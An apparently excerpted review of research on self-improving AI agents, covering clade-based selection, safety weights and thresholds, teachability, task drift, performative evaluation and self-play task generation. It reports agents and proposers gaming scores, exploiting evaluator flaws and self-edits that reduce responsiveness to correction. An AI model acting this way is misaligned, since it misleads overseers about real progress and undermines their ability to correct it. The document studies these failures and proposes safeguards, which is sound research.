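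$$\widehat{\mathrm{CMP}}(a) = \frac{\text{tasks solved by } a \text{ and all its descendants}}{\text{tasks attempted by } a \text{ and all its descendants}}$$

Pooling can reverse a ranking:

| | Own result | Results of two children | Pooled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 30 of 50 (60%) | 20 of 50 and 22 of 50 | 72 of 150 (48%) |
| Agent B | 25 of 50 (50%) | 30 of 50 and 32 of 50 | 87 of 150 (58%) |

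The Huxley-Gödel Machine is more likely to modify agent B than agent A, even though A has the higher score, because B's children have improved on B. The choice is partly random, so that clades (an agent and its descendants) with few results still have a chance of being selected.

The pooled rate averages results across descendants, whereas the true quantity concerns only the agent that the search finally chooses. If one descendant solves 80% of its tasks and four others solve 20%, testing them equally gives a pooled rate of 32%. The system therefore tests promising agents more. If the best descendant gets 60 tasks and the others get 10 each, the pooled rate rises to 56%, which is closer to 80%.

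Wang and colleagues prove that someone who knew the true metaproductivity could make the same decisions as a Gödel machine, Schmidhuber's proof-based design. The theorem assumes that only the final agent's utility counts, that tests are repeatable, that proofs use no resources and that every modification uses the same amount. It does not establish how close the pooled estimate comes to the true value.

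With 800 task evaluations for each method, the Huxley-Gödel Machine raised success on sixty SWE-bench Verified tasks from 40.0% to 56.7%, two tasks more than the Darwin Gödel Machine, which reached 53.3%. On Polyglot, it raised success from 20.3% to 30.5%, compared with 27.1%. It also used less than half as much processor time on SWE-bench Verified and about a seventh as much on Polyglot, partly because it runs tests and modifications in parallel. In the later comparison on SWE-bench Pro, the two methods finished less than two points apart.

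A larger run on all 500 Verified tasks improved the agent from 53.2% to 61.4%. Much of the gain carried over to SWE-bench Lite tasks that the search had not used, where success rose from 34.8% to 40.1%. Liu et al. and Iacob et al. kept the clade-based choice of parents in their own systems.

Clade metaproductivity still depends on the same benchmark and evaluator. If an agent finds a flaw in the scoring and its descendants inherit the exploit, the whole clade gets a high pooled success rate, and the search concentrates on it. Judging agents by their descendants corrects a short-sighted choice of parents, but it does not fix a faulty measure of success.

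Another way to deal with the mismatch is to let the system improve how it modifies itself. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, people wrote the step that turns a failure into an instruction for the next change, and the system can't change that step. *Hyperagents* (2026) describes a version that can. It therefore depends less on better coders also being better at improving themselves, which matters most for agents whose tasks don't involve code.

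### Adding a weighted term or setting a limit

A natural reply to all this is that builders can put whatever is missing into the utility. They could, for example, maximise the score plus μ times safety. Measure both in standard deviations of the candidates' changes, and leave aside the average decline *d*. When the system picks the best of *K* candidates by this sum, the expected change in safety is

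$$\frac{\rho + \mu}{\sqrt{1 + \mu^2 + 2\rho\mu}}\;\kappa_K$$

If safety is merely neglected, so that ρ is 0, a small weight on it helps a lot. With μ at 0.2 and 80 candidates, safety rises by 0.48 standard deviations per round, and the gain in score drops only from 2.43 to 2.38. If ρ is −0.3, the same weight is too small, and safety falls by 0.25 per round. Trying more candidates makes the fall larger. At this ρ, safety improves only if the weight exceeds 0.3. Builders rarely know ρ, and it can change as the search uses up the improvements that don't reduce safety.

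A separate limit keeps the score as the objective but rejects any candidate below a fixed level of safety. If ρ is 0 and half of the 80 candidates pass, the best of the remaining 40 gains about 2.16 standard deviations in score instead of 2.43. If safety is measured exactly, it cannot fall below the limit, however many candidates the system tries. But when score and safety conflict, heavy selection pushes agents towards the limit, and nothing rewards them for staying well above it. The limit must also stay fixed from one version to the next, or small losses in safety will add up.

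Under a weighted sum, gains from a flaw in the scoring can offset a loss of safety. If a point of safety counts for 0.2 points of score, an exploit worth 40 points outweighs a fall in safety from 100% to zero. A limit prevents this, but it depends entirely on the accuracy of the safety test. If each unsafe candidate has a 5% chance of passing by luck, the chance that at least one of 80 passes is 98%. If unsafe agents also score higher, the system will probably adopt one that passed.

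Rare harms are especially hard to test for. To show with 95% confidence that an agent breaks a rule less than 1% of the time, builders need about 300 tests without a single failure. To show that it does so less than once in 10,000 times, they need about 30,000. The search can also produce agents that score well on the safety test without being safer, as happened in the Darwin Gödel Machine's hallucination experiment. An agent that refuses everything would pass many safety tests, so a safety requirement only makes sense alongside a measure of usefulness.

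SafeEvolve combines the two approaches. It ranks skills by estimated usefulness minus estimated risk, and retires any skill whose risk or record of harm crosses a threshold. When Mao and colleagues switched off retirement, the agent retrieved unsafe skills in 17.3% of final tasks instead of 8.7%. Harm rose only from 4.0% to 5.3%, a difference of two tasks in 150 that could be chance, while success rose from 40.7% to 60.7%. The thresholds made the agent retrieve unsafe skills less often, but they also lowered its success rate by 20 percentage points without clearly reducing harm.

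Some limits apply to the agent's internals rather than its behaviour. *Safe Evolution with Circuit Anchors* (2026) proposes finding the parts of a model that handle safety and restricting how far training may shift them. This could help against neglect, where training erodes these parts as a side effect. The method applies only to systems that change weights, and an agent with protected weights can still save an unsafe tool. Shao and colleagues recommend safety tests before any modified part is used, a tested way to restore an earlier version, and human review of every attempt to change goals or safety rules.

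A limit works less well for the capacity to improve further than for safety, because builders want as much of that capacity as possible during a search and may not need it afterwards. The Huxley-Gödel Machine leaves this capacity out of the utility. It chooses which agent to modify using the results of each agent's clade (the agent and its descendants), and chooses which agent to release using each agent's own results.

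### Whether self-modification can weaken later correction

These remedies assume that people can still correct the agent if something goes wrong. *Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One* (Wang, Dorchen and Jin, 2026) argues that self-modification may undermine this assumption. The paper calls an agent teachable if it can still absorb new instructions and feedback after changing itself.

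Their argument starts from the fact that a correction often lowers the measured utility, at least for a while. For example, an agent told to ask before sending emails completes fewer tasks. If the agent can edit how it learns, an edit that makes it respond less to such feedback may raise its utility, in which case a rule that maximises utility will adopt the edit, even if the agent has no wish to resist people. The agent could still pass every current safety test, because the damage would appear only when someone tried to teach it something new.

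Because corrections can lower utility, selection can favour ignoring them if the score includes tasks on which they reduce performance. How often this happens in practice is conjecture. As evidence, Wang, Dorchen and Jin offer a small classification experiment in which they trained one model 2.4 times as far as another. The models had nearly the same accuracy, at 91.5% and 91.7%. The same correction then improved held-out accuracy by 0.44 points in the longer-trained model and 0.50 in the other. The reported margins of error are 0.3 to 0.4 points, so the difference could easily be chance. Neither model modified itself or could choose how to learn, and the researchers present the study as a toy illustration.

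Other research makes parts of the argument plausible. Neural networks can lose some of their ability to learn during long training, an effect called loss of plasticity, but most self-evolving agents keep their weights fixed, so the saved "always" rules that overrode safety instructions are a closer parallel for them. Extra safety training after Absolute-Zero raised one model's share of safe answers only from 59.5% to 62.75%, which did not restore its original level. This shows that damage can be hard to repair, but not that the model had become harder to correct than before, because nobody gave the original model the same training for comparison.

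Before adopting a change, builders could test teachability directly by giving the current agent and the candidate the same new rule, such as asking before any payment, and comparing how often each follows it on fresh tasks. If the current agent complied in 95 of 100 cases and the candidate in 70, they would have reason to reject the candidate even if it scored higher. Wang, Dorchen and Jin propose such tests, along with a minimum level of teachability that every change must preserve. They add that the agent must not be able to edit the check.

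## When tasks or surroundings change after a change is adopted

Even an accurate score measures an agent's performance only under the conditions of the test. The acceptance rule compares two versions on current tasks, but the version it accepts will work on future ones. Those tasks may change for reasons unrelated to the agent, such as a company replacing its accounting software. People and other systems may also react to the new agent. For example, if sellers notice that a purchasing agent always accepts the third offer, they will make two bad offers first. The agent may also influence which tasks it gets, because dissatisfied users go elsewhere or because it writes its own practice tasks.

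In the formula for average utility, $J(A) = \mathbb{E}_{t \sim \mathcal{D}}[V(A,t)]$, drift changes the task distribution $\mathcal{D}$. Reactions mostly change *V*, the score an agent gets on a given task. If an agent influences its tasks, $\mathcal{D}$ depends on *A*, so two versions of the agent face different distributions.

### Tasks that drift

Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Are Self-Evolving Agents Continual Learners?*, tested three methods on streams of tasks that changed without warning. ReasoningBank stores a lesson from each task and later retrieves the most similar one. GEPA rewrites a shared section of the agent's instructions. Meta-Harness can edit prompts, memory files and control code, and accepts an edit only if it raises accuracy on validation tasks of the kind currently arriving.

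One stream began with 50 requests that lacked a necessary detail, which the agent should have asked the user for. The next 50 requests were complete, and the agent lost marks for needless questions. Under GEPA, the agent learned from the first block to ask in 29.8% of incomplete requests, and its accuracy on them rose by 15.5 percentage points. It then learned from the second block to act at once, after which it asked in only 11.2% of incomplete requests and kept just 2.5 points of the gain.

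The second block's changes suited the tasks arriving at the time. The reported averages imply that the changes raised accuracy on complete requests by about 5 points and lowered it on incomplete ones by 13. They therefore raise average accuracy only if more than about 71% of future requests are complete. Every request in the second block was complete, so the feedback could not show the loss on incomplete ones.

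An acceptance rule did not prevent this. In a longer stream, Meta-Harness had learned to ask questions in response to 60.8% of incomplete requests. During the next block, it accepted an edit that replaced the rule to ask with an instruction to run tools immediately. The agent then asked questions in response to 8.5% of incomplete requests, and its accuracy on them fell by 10.2 points.

Learning can also lower performance on tasks the system has not yet seen. After two blocks of database questions, GEPA was instructing the agent to explore with its tools first. This lowered the agent's accuracy on incomplete requests, which it had not yet encountered, by 6.8 points.

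The table shows averages over all four streams, in percentage points. The last column is the sum of the losses before a group of tasks arrived and the losses after its block ended.

| Method | Gain at the end of the stream | Gain on each group right after its block | Loss while other groups were arriving |
|---|---|---|---|
| GEPA | 3.7 | 6.2 | 4.3 |
| ReasoningBank | 2.5 | 3.3 | 1.9 |
| Meta-Harness | 1.4 | 2.2 | 2.1 |

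On average, all three methods left the agent better than it started. Chen and colleagues conclude that methods which learn more also forget more. GEPA fits this pattern, but ReasoningBank learned more and forgot less than Meta-Harness, so the trade-off does not always hold.

Mixing old and new tasks may not solve the problem. When the four groups of the longest stream arrived mixed, GEPA's final gain fell from 5.8 points to 0.9, because rules for different tasks had to share limited space in the same instructions. Storing lessons separately helps when the tasks look different, but complete and incomplete requests use nearly the same words. By the end, ReasoningBank retrieved a lesson from the wrong group for 52% of the incomplete requests.

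In *EvoLink-Bench*, Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) studied streams of tasks in which later tasks depend on earlier results. They too found that saved updates did not necessarily improve later performance, and that gains on some tasks did not always extend to others.

### When people and systems react

The study of such reactions takes its name from *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo et al., 2020). A prediction is performative if it changes the outcome it predicts. For example, a bank that expects an applicant to default charges a higher interest rate, which makes the loan harder to repay. The usual response is to retrain the model on new data. Retraining may settle at a stable point, where the model is the best one for the data its own use produces.

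A stable agent is not necessarily the best one available. Suppose assistant A guesses any details missing from a request, while assistant B asks for them. Users of A write vague requests, while users of B learn to write complete ones. The table gives hypothetical success rates.

| | Users accustomed to A | Users accustomed to B |
|---|---|---|
| Assistant A | 60% | 70% |
| Assistant B | 50% | 80% |

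If A is the incumbent, a test with its current users rejects B, even though B would reach 80% once users had adjusted. Whichever agent is in use stays in use, because each beats the other among its own users. A test that ignores how users react to a change can therefore reject a good change as well as accept a bad one.

*Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey, warns against equating performative prediction with Goodhart's law. In the example, the success rate may measure exactly what the builders want, and the error comes from measuring it among the wrong users. A trial can also mislead because its participants react differently from other users. *Performative Learning Theory* (2026) considers cases where the sample's reactions make a prediction come true while the wider population's reactions make it false. For instance, volunteers in a trial might learn to phrase requests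 in ways that suit an agent, while other users learn to work around it.

*Statistical Inference under Performativity* (2026) extends the framework to self-evolving language models, in which each version helps generate and select the data for the next.

### Right about almost every policy, wrong about every change

Wang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *When Better Gets Worse*, apply this idea to the decision to replace one version of an agent with another. They call each version a policy, π. Let $P(\pi)$ be the value that the evaluator gives a policy, and $W(\pi)$ its value in the world that results when people and systems have responded to it. A change from π to π′ then has two kinds of improvement:

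$$\text{proxy improvement} = P(\pi') - P(\pi)$$

$$\text{deployment improvement} = W(\pi') - W(\pi)$$

The proxy improvement is the improvement the evaluator measures. The deployment improvement is found by comparing policies, each in the world it produces. Improvement Fidelity is the degree to which proxy improvements have the same sign and ordering as deployment improvements, across the changes the system actually proposes.

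An evaluator can rank nearly all policies correctly and still fail this test completely. Wang and colleagues prove it with a simple construction:

1. Take *n* policies whose true values are evenly spaced from 0 to 1.
2. Let the evaluator value every policy exactly, except that it swaps the values of two neighbours.
3. Each of these two values is wrong by 1/(*n* − 1), so the average error over all policies is 2/[*n*(*n* − 1)]. The rank correlation between the evaluator's values and the true ones falls short of 1 by 12/[*n*(*n*² − 1)].
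4. Let the system always propose replacing the better neighbour with the worse one. The evaluator reports an improvement every time, and every time the change is a loss.

With 100 policies, the average error is 0.0002 and the rank correlation is 0.99999, but the evaluator is wrong about every proposed change. Increasing *n* brings both figures arbitrarily close to perfect.

The proof shows only that this can happen. The system has to propose exactly the pair that the evaluator gets wrong, and each mistake lowers performance by only 0.01. But the problem is realistic, because a self-evolving agent usually compares an incumbent with slightly modified copies, whereas a correlation over all policies mostly reflects large, obvious differences. A limit on the evaluator's worst error does give protection, because the evaluator then gets the sign right for any deployment gain or loss of more than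 twice that limit.

The construction does not include reactions to the agent, which are a separate source of error. For example, a self-driving car might learn to change lanes more boldly. In a replay of recorded traffic, the other cars do not respond. A better simulator lets them brake when the car cuts in, and a still better one lets the other drivers learn, over many encounters, to leave smaller gaps. The manoeuvre could look good in the replay but bad in the simulator where drivers learn.

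Wang and colleagues measured such differences in two simplified forms of poker, Leduc and Kuhn, and in a game from the Melting Pot suite in which players can gain by cooperating. Each of the 90 decisions was a choice between keeping the incumbent and adopting one of a fixed set of candidates. In 51 of them, no option that was best by the proxy was also best in deployment. This count does not measure the size of the loss, which is small when the top options are nearly equal.

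In a separate set of 30 Leduc decisions, opponents had different amounts of time to adapt. Of the candidates that the proxy rated as improvements, 2.5% made the agent worse when opponents adapted for one step, and 51.7% did when they adapted for eight. A trial that ended after the first step would have missed nearly all of the candidates that were harmful after eight.

### Spending a few realistic tests where they matter

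Letting the surroundings adapt to every candidate takes a lot of resources, so Wang and colleagues propose PIVOT-KG, which runs a small number of realistic tests where the results are most likely to change the decision. It aims to reduce regret, which is the best option's improvement in deployment minus the chosen option's.

The method first learns from past cases how far proxy improvements tend to differ from deployment improvements, and how these errors are related across candidates. It uses this to estimate each new candidate's deployment improvement, with a range of uncertainty. It then estimates how much testing each candidate would lower the expected regret, divides this by the resources the test would use, and runs the test with the highest ratio. Each test runs the incumbent and the candidate from the same starting state with the same random events, which removes some of the noise.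 The method uses the result to update its estimates, including those for related candidates, and repeats the process until the budget runs out.

Suppose the best current option has a known improvement of 5 points. If another candidate has an expected improvement of μ with a standard deviation of σ, an exact test of it raises the expected value of the final choice by

$$\sigma\,[\varphi(z) - z\,(1-\Phi(z))], \qquad z = \frac{5-\mu}{\sigma}$$

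where φ and Φ are the density and cumulative probability of the standard normal distribution.

| Candidate | Expected improvement | Standard deviation | Value of an exact test |
|---|---|---|---|
| B | 4 points | 3 points | 0.76 points |
| C | −10 points | 3 points | almost 0 |
| D | 4.9 points | 0.1 points | 0.008 points |

B and C are equally uncertain, but only B has a reasonable chance of turning out best. D could easily overtake the leader, but the choice between D and the leader hardly matters.

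The next table compares PIVOT-KG with choosing the tests at random. HighwayEnv is a driving simulator. The units of regret differ between environments, so figures are comparable only within the same environment.

| Setting | Tests per decision | Regret, random tests | Regret, PIVOT-KG | Reduction (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HighwayEnv, eight candidates | 4 | 0.0435 | 0.0055 | 0.0380 (0.0300 to 0.0474) |
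| HighwayEnv, first experiment | 2 | 0.0422 | 0.0374 | 0.0049 (−0.0088 to 0.0199) |
| HighwayEnv, repeat of the first | 2 | 0.0254 | 0.0261 | −0.0006 (−0.0143 to 0.0145) |
| Leduc poker | 2 | 0.046 | 0.009 | 0.036 (0.014 to 0.064) |
| Kuhn poker | 2 | 0.058 | 0.056 | 0.002 (0.000 to 0.006) |
| Melting Pot, long adaptation | 2 | 1.742 | 0.836 | 0.906 (−0.784 to 3.401) |
| Melting Pot, short adaptation | 5 | 1.035 | 1.610 | −0.575 (−1.042 to −0.180) |

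The method clearly helped in Leduc and in the redesigned driving experiment, which had more candidates and more past cases to learn from. It made little difference in Kuhn. It did worse than random testing in one version of Melting Pot, and also in the first driving experiment when there was only one test per decision. In MetaDrive, a second driving simulator, the result was too uncertain to show a benefit.

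Choosing the right candidates to test is not enough if the tests are noisy. PIVOT-KG tested at least one of the two candidates that mattered most in 97% of the 90 game decisions. But by its own estimate, the noise in a test was on average 14 times the gap between the proxy's top two candidates.

Better targeting may not explain the whole gain in driving, either. In the first two driving experiments, the random rule kept the proxy's estimates for untested candidates, while PIVOT-KG corrected them using past cases. If the redesigned experiment did the same, some of its gain came from this correction. In the poker and Melting Pot comparisons in the table, both rules used the same corrections.

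All of this evidence comes from simulations in which the candidates were game strategies and driving manoeuvres, not edits to a language model's harness. Builders of a real agent could use a limited release to some of its users as the realistic test. But if the release is too short or too small, others may not react to the agent as they would after a full release. For example, sellers have little reason to study a purchasing agent that handles one order in a thousand.

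### Agents that influence which tasks they get

In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) described how a system can raise its score by changing its own inputs. A news recommender that predicts clicks can raise its accuracy by learning to predict better or by driving away the readers who are hard to predict.

They built a minimal test of whether a learner takes this second route. At each step, the learner predicts two random numbers that average zero, so the best prediction for each is 0. But if it predicts more than 0.5 for one of them, the other has no variance at the next step. A prediction just above 0.5 adds about 0.25 to the expected squared error now but removes the other number's variance at the next step, so it lowers the total expected error if that variance is greater than 0.25.

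Learners given only ordinary training did not learn the trick, because that training only reduces the current error. Many did learn it when the researchers added population-based training, which repeatedly replaces the worst fifth of a group of learners with copies of the best fifth. The scoring stayed the same, but selection over a longer period rewarded learners that had made their own future easier.

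A self-evolving agent undergoes similar selection. Its versions can change the tasks they are scored on if the system scores them on live requests over several weeks, but not if it uses a fixed benchmark. Krueger and colleagues tried moving learners between copies of the environment, so that none would benefit from the changes it had made. This worked in their minimal tests but not in a simulated news recommender.

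A change in the average splits exactly into a change in skill and a change in tasks:

$$J_{\mathcal{D}'}(A') - J_{\mathcal{D}}(A) = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{t\sim\mathcal{D}'}[V(A',t)-V(A,t)]}_{\text{skill}} + \underbrace{J_{\mathcal{D}'}(A)-J_{\mathcal{D}}(A)}_{\text{tasks}}$$

Suppose the old agent solves 90% of easy tasks and 30% of hard ones, and receives equal numbers of each, so it scores 60%. The new agent solves only 85% and 25%, but 80% of its tasks are easy, so it scores 73%. The old agent would have scored 78% on the new tasks, so the loss of skill lowered the score by 5 points and the easier tasks raised it by 18. Builders can measure both effects by running the old agent on the new tasks, but a chart of average scores over time doesn't separate them.

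### Tasks the system writes for itself

The risk is greatest when a system writes its own practice tasks. In self-play, one model (the proposer) writes problems, another (the solver) attempts them, and training updates both. If the proposer were rewarded whenever the solver succeeded, it could get the maximum reward by asking for 1 + 1 every time.

Designers therefore reward the proposer for setting difficult tasks. In *Absolute Zero* (2025), one model acts as both proposer and solver. If a share *s* of the solver's attempts succeed, the proposer's reward is 1 − *s*, provided that some attempts succeed and some fail. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) calls another measure, *s*(1 − *s*), a learnability score. It is highest, at 0.25, when half the attempts succeed, and falls to 0.09 when 90% do.

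Rewarding a task generator for keeping an agent's success rate near a target makes that rate useless as a measure of the agent's progress. The generator in *GenEnv* (2025) aims for a success rate of 50%. The agent's rate rose from 13.8% to between 40% and 60%, then mostly stayed there because the generator adjusted the tasks as the agent improved.

Proposers also learn to earn the reward without writing useful problems. In *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance*, Bailey, Wen and colleagues (2026) trained a model to prove 3,323 theorems in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every proof. The proposer wrote an easier problem related to each unsolved theorem. It earned nothing if the solver always failed or if the problem was among the easiest 30% of its batch.

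Over a long run, the problems became convoluted. More than 80% had conclusions of the form "A or B", compared with under 10% of the original theorems. Conclusions also grew to nearly ten times the usual length. The solver got more problems it could learn from, but the extra ones did not help it prove more of the target theorems.

The researchers then had a copy of the initial model, the Guide, score each problem for relevance and clarity, and multiplied the proposer's reward by this score. The problems stayed close to the originals in form. The solver was projected to eventually prove 67.1% of the theorems with the Guide and 65.5% without it, a modest difference given that the projections vary by about 1.1 points. When the researchers removed both the Guide and the link to unsolved theorems, self-play did no better than ordinary training on the theorems. The link therefore seems to have mattered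 more than the Guide.

*CompassPlay* (2026) provides the clearest evidence of a shift towards familiar tasks. Its proposer was given a theorem that the solver had already proved and wrote a new problem. It received a higher reward if training on the new problem would push the solver's weights in the same direction as training on the old proof. Copying the old theorem achieved this easily, and 96% of the eligible problems were near copies by round 75. Many differed only in their variable names. Multiplying the reward by a measure of novelty kept the share of near copies below 0.5% in the later rounds.

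Novelty alone was not a good reward either. It led to about 8 fewer solved theorems on average than rewarding difficulty did, while the combined reward led to about 14 more than rewarding difficulty. Each method had only one run, and even 14 theorems is a small gain out of 3,323.

These systems show that a proposer can earn a reward for difficulty or usefulness with problems that teach the solver little. None of them rewarded the proposer for easy problems, so they do not show how often a system without safeguards against them would drift towards easy problems.

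Some self-written tasks have no correct answer. In *Survive or Collapse* (Pu, Weng and colleagues, 2026), a small Qwen model wrote Python programs and predicted their output. A filter admitted a program only if it ran and gave the same output twice. With the filter, accuracy on separate test problems rose from about 14% to 71% when the solver's reward depended on the true output, and to 67% when the reward depended only on agreement among the solver's own answers. Without the filter, accuracy fell below 1% under both rewards.

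Agreement is easy on a meaningless task, so the solver's reward rose nearly to its maximum as its accuracy collapsed. Rewarding true answers did not help either, because many of the unfiltered programs had random outputs. In a simpler language where every program has exactly one output, solvers rewarded for true answers did not collapse even without the filter.

The average over a wider set of tests hid part of the damage. When the filter let through 40% of the faulty programs, accuracy at predicting outputs was 0.4%, but that average was 32.9%, slightly above its starting level of 31.3%. The strictest filter gave the best results, but late in training fewer than 1% of the proposer's tasks entered the training pool, so Pu and colleagues suggest occasionally adding tasks from outside.

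Outside tasks can also influence which problems the proposer writes. In a coding experiment, *CompassPlay* rewarded the proposer for problems that would help the solver with 32 mathematics problems the proposer never saw. After the same number of training steps, average accuracy was 1.5 points higher on coding and 2.7 points higher on mathematics than with *Absolute Zero*'s difficulty reward. But each step took longer to compute, and with equal computing time the advantage was only about 1 point on coding and 0.7 points on mathematics.

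Whatever reward the proposer gets, builders need to test the solver on tasks the system did not write to tell whether it has improved. Those tasks also become less representative as users' needs change. Builders can add recent requests to the test, but they then have to run the earlier agent on them as well. Otherwise, they will mistake the effect of the new tasks for a change in the agent's skill.
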